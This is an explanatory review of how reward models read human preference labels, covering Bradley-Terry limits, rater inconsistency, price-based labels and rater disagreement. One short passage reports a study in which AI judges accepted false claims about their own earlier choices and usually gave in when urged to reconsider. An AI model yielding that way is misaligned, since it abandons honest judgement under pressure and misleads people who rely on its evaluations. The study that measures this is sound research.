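Some questions should get the same answer whoever is asking. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and Shirali and colleagues prefer a single policy where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A chatbot can reasonably give a shorter explanation of the sky to a user who likes short answers, but it shouldn't tell a user who likes the sea theory that the theory is right.

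## The view that choice frequencies are not a realistic model of preference

Suppose T is a copy of the short sky answer, A, with "light" misspelled as "lihgt". Nearly every rater will choose A over T, and nearly every rater will also choose A over C, the answer that says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. If both labels are 0.99, the Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a score gap of 4.6, more than five times the gap of 0.85 between A and the long answer, B. But C misinforms the reader, while T only has a typo that most readers would forgive.

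*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes this argument using two examples, a corrected spelling error and a corrected medical error. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. But that frequency depends on how easily people can see which response is better, and a trivial improvement can be very easy to see. A large score gap may therefore mean only that the comparison was easy. A label near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the difference may hardly matter or may matter a lot to people who disagree.

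IPO drops the logistic formula but still sets its gaps by choice frequency, so correcting the typo counts for more than twice as much as choosing the right length. Graded labels, and the margins and weights built on them, could distinguish T from C. Some critics also doubt that raters' choices are random in the way the model requires, or that raters have a stable preference at all.

### The trivial bonus

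The Bradley-Terry rule is the two-option case of a choice model that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce gave each option a fixed value and made the chance of choosing it proportional to that value. Economists had already described choices that this model can't fit. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces one example to Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958 and retells a version that Luce and Patrick Suppes credited to L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, and the child still can't decide. Asked to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

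In Luce's model, if the child always chooses the bicycle with the bell over the one without, and chooses the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, then the child must always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony. Amos Tversky retold the story in 1972 with a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and a trip to Paris with a small cash bonus.

Tversky's own model, elimination by aspects, avoids the problem because it assumes that people choose between two options using only the features they don't share. *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which Paris and Rome are each worth 1,000 and the bonus is worth 1. Between Paris and Rome, each is chosen half the time. Paris with the bonus is always chosen over plain Paris, because the bonus is the only difference between them, but it is chosen over Rome with probability 1001/2001, or 50.02%.

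Near-duplicates cause a related problem when there are more than two options. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit Gerard Debreu with identifying the main shortcoming of Luce's model in 1960. In Debreu's example, a listener slightly prefers a Debussy recording to either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Luce's model predicts that the listener will probably pick Beethoven when all three are available, because it treats the second Beethoven recording as a separate option.

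Reward models can make the same mistake. Suppose A beats T with probability 0.99, while A and T each beat B with probability 0.7, since a typo won't change anyone's mind about length. If the three pairs are equally common, this is the best Bradley-Terry fit:

| Pair | Label | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over T | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| T over B | 0.70 | 0.54 |

All three predictions are wrong. A's score gap over B has more than doubled, from 0.85 to 1.79, only because A also beat a misspelled copy of itself. The same happens with IPO, where the gap between A and B rises from 2 to 3.6 at τ = 0.1 when the three answers are equally common.

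### Easy and hard comparisons

Experiments also show that choice frequency reflects how easy two options are to compare, as well as how much they differ. According to He and Natenzon, Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape and 67% of the time against the other. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry formula turns these frequencies into gaps of 1.73 and 0.71. This evidence is unusually clear because few studies of preference have a true size to check against.

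Choices between lotteries follow the same pattern. Researchers at Caltech adjusted two lotteries for each of 21 students until the student chose each about half the time. The students then compared both with a third lottery that was clearly better than one of them in every respect. They chose the third lottery over that one 95% of the time, but over the other only 78% of the time. Female túngara frogs also break the rule when choosing between mating calls. They chose call B over call A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%.

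The Bradley-Terry model requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Psychologists call this strong stochastic transitivity. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, report violations in 25% of triplets in one study of gambles, 26% in another, and 46% when people chose which celebrity they would rather talk to for an hour. Chance probably accounts for some of these violations, since each frequency came from a limited number of choices, but it wouldn't explain why they tend to follow a pattern. When two options are alike in one respect, people pay more attention to their other differences, which makes one option look much better than the other.

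He and Natenzon analyse a model that allows for this:

P(A preferred to B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)).

Here u is the value of a response, the distance d measures how different the two responses are, and F is an increasing curve such as the logistic function. Correcting the typo might add 0.046 to the value across a distance of 0.01, and replacing the sea explanation might add 4.6 across a distance of 1. The ratio of added value to distance is 4.6 in both cases, so both labels are 0.99. The distance acts like the noise scale implicit in DPO's β, except that it varies from pair to pair.

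He and Natenzon prove that this model fits a set of choice probabilities exactly when the probabilities satisfy a weaker rule. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the weaker rule requires A to beat C more than 60% of the time. The stronger rule requires at least 80%. The choices over rectangles, lotteries and frogs all satisfy the weaker rule. But under this model, a label of 0.7 on one pair gives only the ratio of value to distance, so a developer who wants the value has to learn the distance from other comparisons.

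### A rater is not a coin

The Bradley-Terry model assigns a probability to each choice, but a rater who prefers short answers doesn't choose at random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what must be true of raters for the formula to hold anyway. In this account, each response has one true score r, and each rater adds a personal bias b. A given rater always picks A if r(A) + b(A) is greater than r(B) + b(B), so the only randomness is in which rater gets the question.

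The share of raters who choose A then depends on how their biases vary. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between a rater's two biases has a standard logistic distribution. The difference has this distribution when the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. A Gaussian difference gives a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The gap implied by a label of 0.99 is 5.4 times the gap implied by a label of 0.7 under the logistic assumption, and 4.4 times under the Gaussian one.

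That difference is modest, but the biases must also vary by the same amount on every pair, which is plainly false for A and T. A rater's feelings about short answers apply equally to both, so her biases cancel and even a tiny difference in score decides the choice. You'd therefore expect the trivial bonus from raters like these.

The sky pair violates the assumption in a different way. If seven raters have a bias of 5 towards the short answer and three have a bias of 5 towards the long one, the short answer's vote share is 0.7 whenever the two answers' true scores differ by less than 5.

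Sun and colleagues use this account to support the Bradley-Terry model, and note that the formula also follows if the scores are fixed and each comparison is random. Real people fall between these two descriptions. In experiments that Rieskamp and colleagues review, people changed their minds on about 25% of repeated choices between closely matched gambles. In a larger study, 53 people faced the same hundred choices in five sessions. They reversed 11% of their choices between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two. Only one person was perfectly consistent over the last three. So raters are somewhat inconsistent, but on most pairs they reverse themselves much less often than the 42% expected if each choice were an independent 70–30 draw.

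### Whether there is a preference to measure

Raters may also answer without having a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

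They looked for both in PRISM, the collection of ratings from people with varied values, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings of similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another with the same meaning.

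Inconsistent raters also tended to judge content less harmful. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random error, removing these raters shouldn't shift the average in one direction. But part of the shift may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The lenient raters may also hold a real view that would be lost by filtering them out.

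All these judgements are ratings of single items, not choices between two responses. Someone who rates the short sky answer 63 one week and 85 the next may prefer it to the long answer both times. The PluriHarms comparison also uses only seven pairs of prompts, of which three had the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They accept that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

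If a rater has no preference and picks at random, her votes will average about 0.5 once developers collect enough of them, which correctly implies no gap between the two responses. Her votes are misleading if something irrelevant, such as wording or order, consistently pushes her choices one way. A label of 0.7 might then result from A usually appearing first.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters remember what they chose. Fifty Prolific participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. After some choices, a page showed the response they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. In one trial, a participant was asked to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning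 star, and chose the one that linked the name to Venus. The page then showed the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Participants missed 91% of the swaps, but this isn't an error rate for preference labels, because they had made their choices before each swap. The page showed one response with no A or B label, so they could notice the swap only by remembering the text. Language models sorted the explanations by which response they fitted, and Wu checked the sorting by hand. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation fitted the response the person had originally chosen, compared with 21% where it fitted the one on screen. Most of the rest were too vague to trace to either. Many participants therefore kept some memory of their reasons even when they missed the swap. The study shows that a rater's explanation is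 weak evidence for her label, but not that she would choose differently if she saw the pair again.

AI judges can also accept false statements about what they chose. Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the opposite response. Nine almost always objected, but some did so only because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 choose without giving reasons, it accepted the false statement 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

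### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers should ask people how much an improvement is worth. They begin with an impossibility theorem. An algorithm that receives only records of which response is better for each prompt cannot pick the most preferred model for every possible set of models and every possible preference.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. Two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They therefore produce identical data, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. In the paper's illustration, one model corrects a medical error worth 100 and the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each, so counting wins selects the model with the small improvements.

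The theorem is correct but covers less than the paper's summary suggests. It assumes data that records each comparison as a settled fact, with no frequencies, so it doesn't cover a label of 0.7. Whitfill and Slocum need the separate argument about spelling and medical errors to rule out learning the sizes from frequencies. The theorem also matters only when a model can't give the best answer to every prompt. As evidence that real training involves such trade-offs, they tracked 100 held-out pairs during DPO training, and the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it started. Noisy labels or poor generalisation could also have caused some of those increases.

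Their remedy comes from economics. A labeller picks the better response, then gives the most she would pay to get it instead of the other one. The reward model learns to make the score gap equal to this price, w. In the DPO version, called CDPO, the loss is

(βh − w)².

If correcting the typo is worth 0.05 and replacing the sea explanation is worth 5, the targets for h at β = 0.1 are 0.5 and 50. If every pair had the same price, this loss would be the same as IPO's. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if prices cover every pair, training on them finds the most preferred model. The proof assumes that prices measure value exactly, that a dollar is worth the same whatever else the labeller gets, and that the value of a model is the sum of its value on each prompt. It also uses only the developer's preference as the target, so it doesn't address disagreement between users.

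Five labellers, a mix of students and freelancers paid about $15 an hour, made more than 25,000 judgements. Giving a price made each pair take 6% to 10% longer. In one pair with a high price, the rejected response to a question about data structures was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low price, both responses explained the nuclear family accurately, but one was more formal and informative. Each training pair was priced by only one labeller. On a small set that several labellers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

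On held-out pairs, CDPO's score gaps predicted the prices with 56% lower squared error than DPO's did. Whitfill and Slocum take this as a sign that prices carry information beyond which response won. But CDPO's training minimized this same squared error on prices, while DPO's training used no prices. Squared loss also keeps predictions close to the average price, while DPO on hard labels can keep widening its gaps. CDPO might therefore have had a lower error than DPO even with the training prices shuffled among the pairs and the winners unchanged. Training on shuffled prices would have tested this.

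### How well the prices work

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments. The first asked people which of two models they preferred. The models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge each model as a whole. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, and DPO did so in 83%. The whole difference came from the 48 trials in which the methods disagreed. This is the best evidence for prices, because people judged the resulting models themselves. However, Whitfill and Slocum had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

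In the second experiment, a reward model replaced people and scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. CDPO trained on the score differences, while DPO trained only on which response scored higher. CDPO's responses had a 50% higher average reward than DPO's, and its advantage in ranking responses was greatest on pairs with large score differences. But the labels had none of the noise in the prices people gave, and a reward model also did the grading, so the experiment shows what CDPO could achieve with near-perfect measurements of preference strength.

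The third experiment used the human prices to train Mistral 7B. The table shows how often each model favoured the better response on held-out data, first counting every pair equally and then weighting pairs by price.

| β | DPO | CDPO | DPO, weighted by price | CDPO, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

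At β = 0.1, the setting for the main results, CDPO was no better than DPO overall but did better on the pairs that labellers valued most. It also did better on pairs where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged that the responses differed in substance (47% against 45%), and worse on those where it judged that they differed in style (56% against 67%). On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO 3.8%, which the paper describes as 55% more wins, though the difference is about two percentage points. The pattern fits the theory, but changing β moved CDPO's unweighted result from 65% to 34%, a much larger effect than the choice of loss had at two of the three settings. None of the experiments included IPO, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the prices rather than from having finite targets.

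The prices are open to doubt because nobody paid them. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge this and cite research that found no major difference between stated and actual payments. Exaggerating every price by the same factor wouldn't matter, because it would leave the order and ratios of the rewards unchanged. But labellers may exaggerate some prices more than others. For example, they might say they would pay a lot for safe medical advice because it sounds responsible and they don't have to pay. A labeller is also guessing what an answer would be worth to someone else, and can't put a high price on correcting a medical error that she doesn't notice.

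People sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people one bet with a good chance of a modest win and another with a small chance of a large one. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downward, so "amount to win dominates bids but not choices". Whitfill and Slocum's labellers ranked the responses before pricing them, which prevents an outright reversal on a pair, but their prices could still depend too heavily on whatever is easiest to express in money, such as a mistake in a tax calculation.

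Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because across the whole dataset they have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This doesn't follow, because the model's logistic curve describes how choices vary on one pair with a given score gap. It doesn't restrict how the gaps vary between pairs, which depends on the responses the developers collected. A dataset of only typo corrections could have nearly identical gaps and still fit the model perfectly. Even if every price contained logistic noise, the spread across pairs would also reflect real differences between them. A proper test would need prices from many people for the same pair, but the training data has only one price for each.

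### What other comparisons reveal

Defenders of ordinary comparisons can reply that comparing each response with several others reveals the strength of preferences. The misspelled answer, T, would still beat the long answer about 70% of the time, while the sea explanation would almost always lose to it. A reward model trained on these results could learn that a false explanation is a much more serious fault than a typo. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes standard RLHF as relying entirely on this kind of generalisation between comparisons to learn preference strength.

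The reply works fairly well within a prompt or among similar prompts. Two independently written answers rarely differ by a single misspelled word, so pairs like A and T should be uncommon, and developers can remove near-duplicates. The reply works less well between unlike prompts, because raters can compare any number of sky answers without showing whether a better sky answer is worth more than a better answer about medication. The Bradley-Terry model puts both on one scale only by assuming that choices are equally noisy in both cases.

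Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer preference strength without asking raters for it. Their method ranks comparisons from the same rater by response time, treating faster choices as stronger preferences. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to comparisons with stronger inferred preferences. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit, so the gain came from the information in them.

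However, response time, like choice frequency, can reflect how easy a difference is to spot rather than how much it matters. A rater who spots "lihgt" will choose the correct version almost at once, but may need a minute to see that a plausible medical answer is wrong. Agreement between raters, which Kaufmann and colleagues also use as a signal, is the same measure as the vote share. Asking people which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu and colleagues propose, addresses the spelling problem more directly and doesn't involve money.

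### When the order is enough

The other reply is that developers often don't need to know how strong a preference is. If a system writes several answers to one question and returns the one with the highest score, only their order matters. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model therefore only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true scores is good enough. On the sky question, A should come first whether its lead over T is 0.05 or 4.6.

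Wrong labels also affect the order of scores less than the size of the gaps between them. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels for a small reward model, its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. Reversing 16% halved the average score gap. However, the responses the reward model selected got worse as more labels were reversed, so accuracy on pairs doesn't fully measure how useful a ranking is.

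Knowing which response is better is not enough when a policy can change only a limited amount across all prompts. Suppose one prompt offers a choice between A and T, which contains a typo, and another offers a choice between correct medical advice and a dangerous mistake. Both labels are 0.99, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half. At β = 1, the trained policy makes each error 1% of the time. If correcting the medical mistake is worth 100 and correcting the typo is worth 0.2, a policy at the same total KL distance could do much better by making the typo 2.4% of the time and the medical mistake almost never. The problem largely disappears when β is small and the model can learn both corrections, because both errors become very rare.

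The strength of a preference also matters when the model can't be sure its answer is right, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as a choice between a safe option and a risky one. Suppose a user asks about a dose of medicine. The model can state a dose, which will be correct 95% of the time and dangerous otherwise, or tell the user to check the leaflet. Raters prefer a correct dose to the leaflet advice 70% of the time, and prefer the leaflet advice to a dangerous dose 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score differences of about 0.85 and 4.6. The expected gain in score from stating a dose is therefore 0.95 × 0.85 − 0.05 × 4.6, or about 0.58, so a model that maximizes expected score should state one. The leaflet advice would have the higher expected score only if a dangerous dose scored more than 16 below it. At that difference, no more than about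 one rater in ten million would choose the dangerous dose over the leaflet advice, which is too rare for any panel of raters to measure.

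## Whether the data can tell these meanings apart

The five views differ partly over how a chatbot should treat people who disagree, which no dataset can settle, but they also rest on factual claims that developers could test. A developer has to know why the raters split to decide whether to match a label of 0.7, correct it or serve each group separately. Using "slightly better" as a substitute for seven votes in ten makes sense only if raters agree more on comparisons that get stronger grades.

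### Three populations with the same label

In most preference data, each rater is anonymous, sees a pair once, and has to pick A or B. Pukdee and colleagues show that these votes encode the probability that one response beats another. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what that probability does not determine. They assume that some raters may have no strict preference and that these raters choose A or B with equal probability when the interface forces a choice.

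Three different populations of raters would then give the short sky answer, A, 70% of the votes. Every rater could pick A 70% of the time. Or 70% of them could always pick A and 30% always pick B. Or 40% could always pick A while the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin, which adds another 30 percentage points for A.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | The same rater, asked twice, disagrees with herself | Raters who answer "neither" if allowed |
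|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Divided public | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent majority | 42% | 30% | 60% |

DPO has the same target gap in every row, although only the divided public needs different answers for different users. In the population with the indifferent majority, nobody prefers B, so a model could always give A without disappointing anyone.

Collecting more votes doesn't help if each rater votes only once, because ten thousand raters would still split 70–30 in all three populations. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such votes determine only the average direction of preference. A statistical test that uses only these votes can't tell two populations with the same average apart any better than a coin toss. If a preference for A counts as 1, a preference for B as −1 and indifference as 0, a label of 0.7 means an average of 0.4. The share of indifferent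 answers could be anything from 0 to 60%. Persistent disagreement, which they write as τ (unrelated to IPO's τ), is the variance across raters of each rater's average answer. It could be anything from 0 up to 0.84 minus the indifferent share. In the table it is 0 for the waverers, 0.84 for the divided public and 0.24 for the population with the indifferent majority.

Indifferent raters may not split evenly between A and B. Suppose A always appears on the left, 30% of raters prefer B, and the other 70% are indifferent and click whatever is on the left. The label is again 0.7, although nobody prefers A. Randomising the order for each rater makes the indifferent raters equally likely to choose A or B.

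### Asking again, and allowing "neither"

Asking the same raters the question again recovers much of the information the fraction leaves out. A rater who picks A with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over raters, this probability equals the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus twice the variance of p. The difference between the two disagreement rates therefore measures how much raters differ from one another, and Saravanan and colleagues show that it equals τ/2. For the sky pair, the difference is 0 percentage points among the waverers, 42 in the divided public and 12 with the indifferent majority.

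If ten raters each judge the same pair twice and none switches, it's very unlikely that every rater wavers, picking A with 70% probability each time, because ten such raters would all repeat their first answer only 0.4% of the time. Telling a 42% reversal rate from a 30% one is much harder and would take roughly 130 raters on a single pair.

Repeats can't show whether anyone is indifferent, though. Suppose half the raters pick A 94.5% of the time and the other half pick it 45.5% of the time. The label is 0.7 and raters reverse themselves 30% of the time, as with the indifferent majority, but everyone leans at least slightly one way. An "abstain" or "neither" button separates these two cases. Developers still need the repeats to distinguish the waverers from the divided public, since neither group would press the button.

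A single button also doesn't distinguish people who find the answers equally good from people who can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would, and Christiano and colleagues' video interface already had both. Once a dataset records ties, a loss can assign ties their own probability, as in Chen and colleagues' extension of DPO.

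Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, generated from the model used in their proofs. They created 360 pairs, a third with high persistent disagreement, a third with many indifferent answers and a third with little of either. A rule then chose whether to treat the split as noise, personalise the response or ask for more feedback. It did no better than guessing when given forced single votes. Repeated votes allowed it to identify persistent disagreement and abstentions allowed it to identify indifference, but it needed both to choose reliably among all three actions.

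Each artificial pair had 512 single votes and up to 64 votes of each richer kind, far more than real pairs get. In theory, about 15,000 raters who answer twice, plus about 61,000 single votes, are enough to guarantee 95% confidence in classifying one pair when both quantities lie at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. Fewer may also be enough, but these numbers suggest that developers should estimate persistent disagreement across many pairs instead of one at a time.

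The rule also requires more feedback whenever many raters abstain, which is too cautious for the sky pair with the indifferent majority. In that pair, 60% of raters answered "neither" and 40% chose A, so more feedback would add little because nobody chose B.

### Memory, slips and shared mistakes

The formula for repeats assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of her first, apart from her stable leanings, but raters may remember what they said. If half the waverers remembered and repeated their first answer, the waverers' reversal rate would fall from 42% to 21%. The formula would then give a persistent disagreement of 0.42, half the maximum for this label, even though the population has none. A rater who changes her mind for good between sessions causes the opposite error, because her settled views look like wavering.

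Developers can reduce the effect of memory by waiting before asking again and by hiding the first answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did both, and its participants repeated their preference 68% of the time. To interpret that figure, we would also need to know how often two different participants disagreed about the same pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence on inconsistent raters is less direct, because they compared ratings of similar items instead of asking raters to repeat a choice.

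Even independent repeats can't separate wavering from slips. If every rater prefers A but clicks the wrong button 30% of the time, each answer favours A with probability 0.7, and two answers from the same rater differ 42% of the time. True wavering can produce the same pattern, however often she answers, though only slips call for correcting the label.

Votes on other pairs can settle this, because people waver mostly over close calls but can misclick on any pair. If raters who see the same pair twice reverse their vote on only 4% of pairs where one response is plainly better, at most about 2% of their votes on those pairs are random slips. A slip rate of 30% on the sky pair would then be hard to believe, unless long answers make raters unusually careless.

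Repeated votes on the same pair also can't distinguish taste from a shared misconception. A rater who believes that the sky reflects the sea will choose that explanation every time, just as a rater who likes detail will always choose the longer answer. Saravanan and colleagues accept that persistent disagreement may come from different values or from something less important, such as a different reading of the task. A third vote wouldn't help tell these causes apart, but checking the facts and asking raters how they understood the task would.

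### Choosing among three answers

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one binary comparison from each rater can't reveal what kinds of rater there are, even with infinitely many raters. The paper's model describes each response by a set of features and each rater by the weight they put on each feature. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite, the votes on every pair split 50–50, just as they would if no rater put weight on any feature.

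Offering three responses at once can distinguish raters who disagree about length from raters who don't care about it. Suppose a short, a medium and a long explanation of the sky have brevity scores of 1, 0 and −1. Half the raters value each answer at 3 times its score, and the other half at −3 times its score. Each answer then wins half the time in every pair. But when raters choose one favourite out of three, the medium answer gets only about 5% of the votes and the others get about 48% each. Raters who didn't care about length would give each answer a third.

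Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices identify the full distribution of weights if the features vary enough. Raters only need to name a favourite, not rank all three responses. The result depends on an assumed formula for how people choose. Without that assumption, identical raters who dislike middling options could produce the same 48–5–48 split. Asking the same people twice would show whether this was happening, without relying on the formula.

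Knowing which choices came from the same person would also reveal the two groups in this example, because someone who picks the short answer over the medium one will nearly always pick the medium one over the long one. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO for differences between raters. A few comparisons per person don't determine every detail of a population, according to Chidambaram and colleagues, but they may be enough to find its main groups.

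Their training method, EM-DPO, searches for such groups without labels showing who belongs to which. It starts with several copies of the language model, one for each supposed type of rater. It uses each rater's choices to calculate the probability that she belongs to each type. It then trains each copy on everyone's data, weighting each rater by her probability of belonging to that copy's type, and repeats both steps. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks short answers 90% of the time while the other picks them 10% of the time. A rater who picks one short answer has a 90% probability of belonging to the first type, and after three in a row the probability is 99.9%. A further step combines the copies into a single policy that limits how much the worst-served type loses.

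Developers choose the number of types, so finding two groups doesn't prove there are two. A better test is whether a rater's estimated type predicts her choices on new pairs, which it won't if all raters waver in the same way.

### Why raters disagree in practice

The best evidence about real disagreements comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, each judged by four people, and about 12,000 from HelpSteer2, each judged by three to five. MultiPref's raters compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5. For HelpSteer2, the paper treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

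"Diverging Preferences" calls a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. A pair wouldn't count if seven people found A slightly better and three found B slightly better, so these figures understate how often raters disagree about which response is better.

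Zhang and colleagues then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded possible reasons for each split, often more than one.

| Possible reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Annotators disagreed about responses that differed in length. When a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response took 356 words and the other 53. Annotators also disagreed when the request was unclear. A HelpSteer2 user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and one response described itself as a robust and scalable server while the other displayed a command prompt. They also disagreed about refusals, including which of two ways of declining a request was better.

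From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The table makes it hard to defend a method that treats every minority vote as an error. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons by reading the responses, without asking the raters or repeating the comparisons. Raters could disagree about length because they have firm but different tastes, or because each rater's preference changes from day to day. When three of them independently labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. Almost a quarter of the HelpSteer2 examples also have errors in the responses, and checking the facts in those cases might show that one side was right.

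Each of the four votes on a MultiPref pair comes from a different person, so the limit that Saravanan and colleagues proved applies to any single pair. But MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, which allows a partial test across pairs. If a rater's past preference for long answers predicts her next vote better than her colleagues' votes alone do, some of the disagreement must be persistent. If knowing who voted adds nothing, wavering becomes a more plausible explanation, although the predictive model might not have captured the relevant pattern.

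### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model trained on many single votes can in principle learn that raters split 70–30 on a certain kind of pair. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on either the majority label for each pair or every individual vote, then evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The models' scores favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every vote.

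The models' scores did differ somewhat between these kinds of pairs. One model, trained on combined ratings to predict HelpSteer2's ratings directly, had an average score gap of 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed and 1.22 on diverging pairs. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. The model therefore scored strongly contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

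Zhang and colleagues measured this more directly by testing how well a small score gap identifies a pair with significant disagreement. They used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on every vote scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, so the gaps in MultiPref tended to be slightly larger on divided pairs than on agreed ones.

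One possible reason is that responses can differ greatly in a feature, such as length, that the model has learned to reward and that people disagree about. The model may correctly predict the average vote across all long-versus-short pairs without identifying which of those pairs are contentious. A score gap of 0.85 therefore isn't good evidence that people would split 70–30 on a particular pair.

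Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' models do, but also learns from ties and grades. A reward difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Suppose the average reward difference between two responses is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of raters would call the first response slightly better. With a standard deviation of 2, 40% would call the first significantly better and 11% would call the second significantly better. The pattern of grades therefore distinguishes these cases even though the average difference is the same.

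| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier distributional model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Distributional model with ties and grades | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Model of the full 1–5 ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

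The new distributional model predicts winners as accurately as an ordinary reward model, but it detects disagreement only weakly. Even at the best score, 0.648, it ranks a pair that raters agreed on as more divided than one they disagreed on about a third of the time. Its output is far from a substitute for raters' votes, though it may be useful for choosing which pairs should get more raters.

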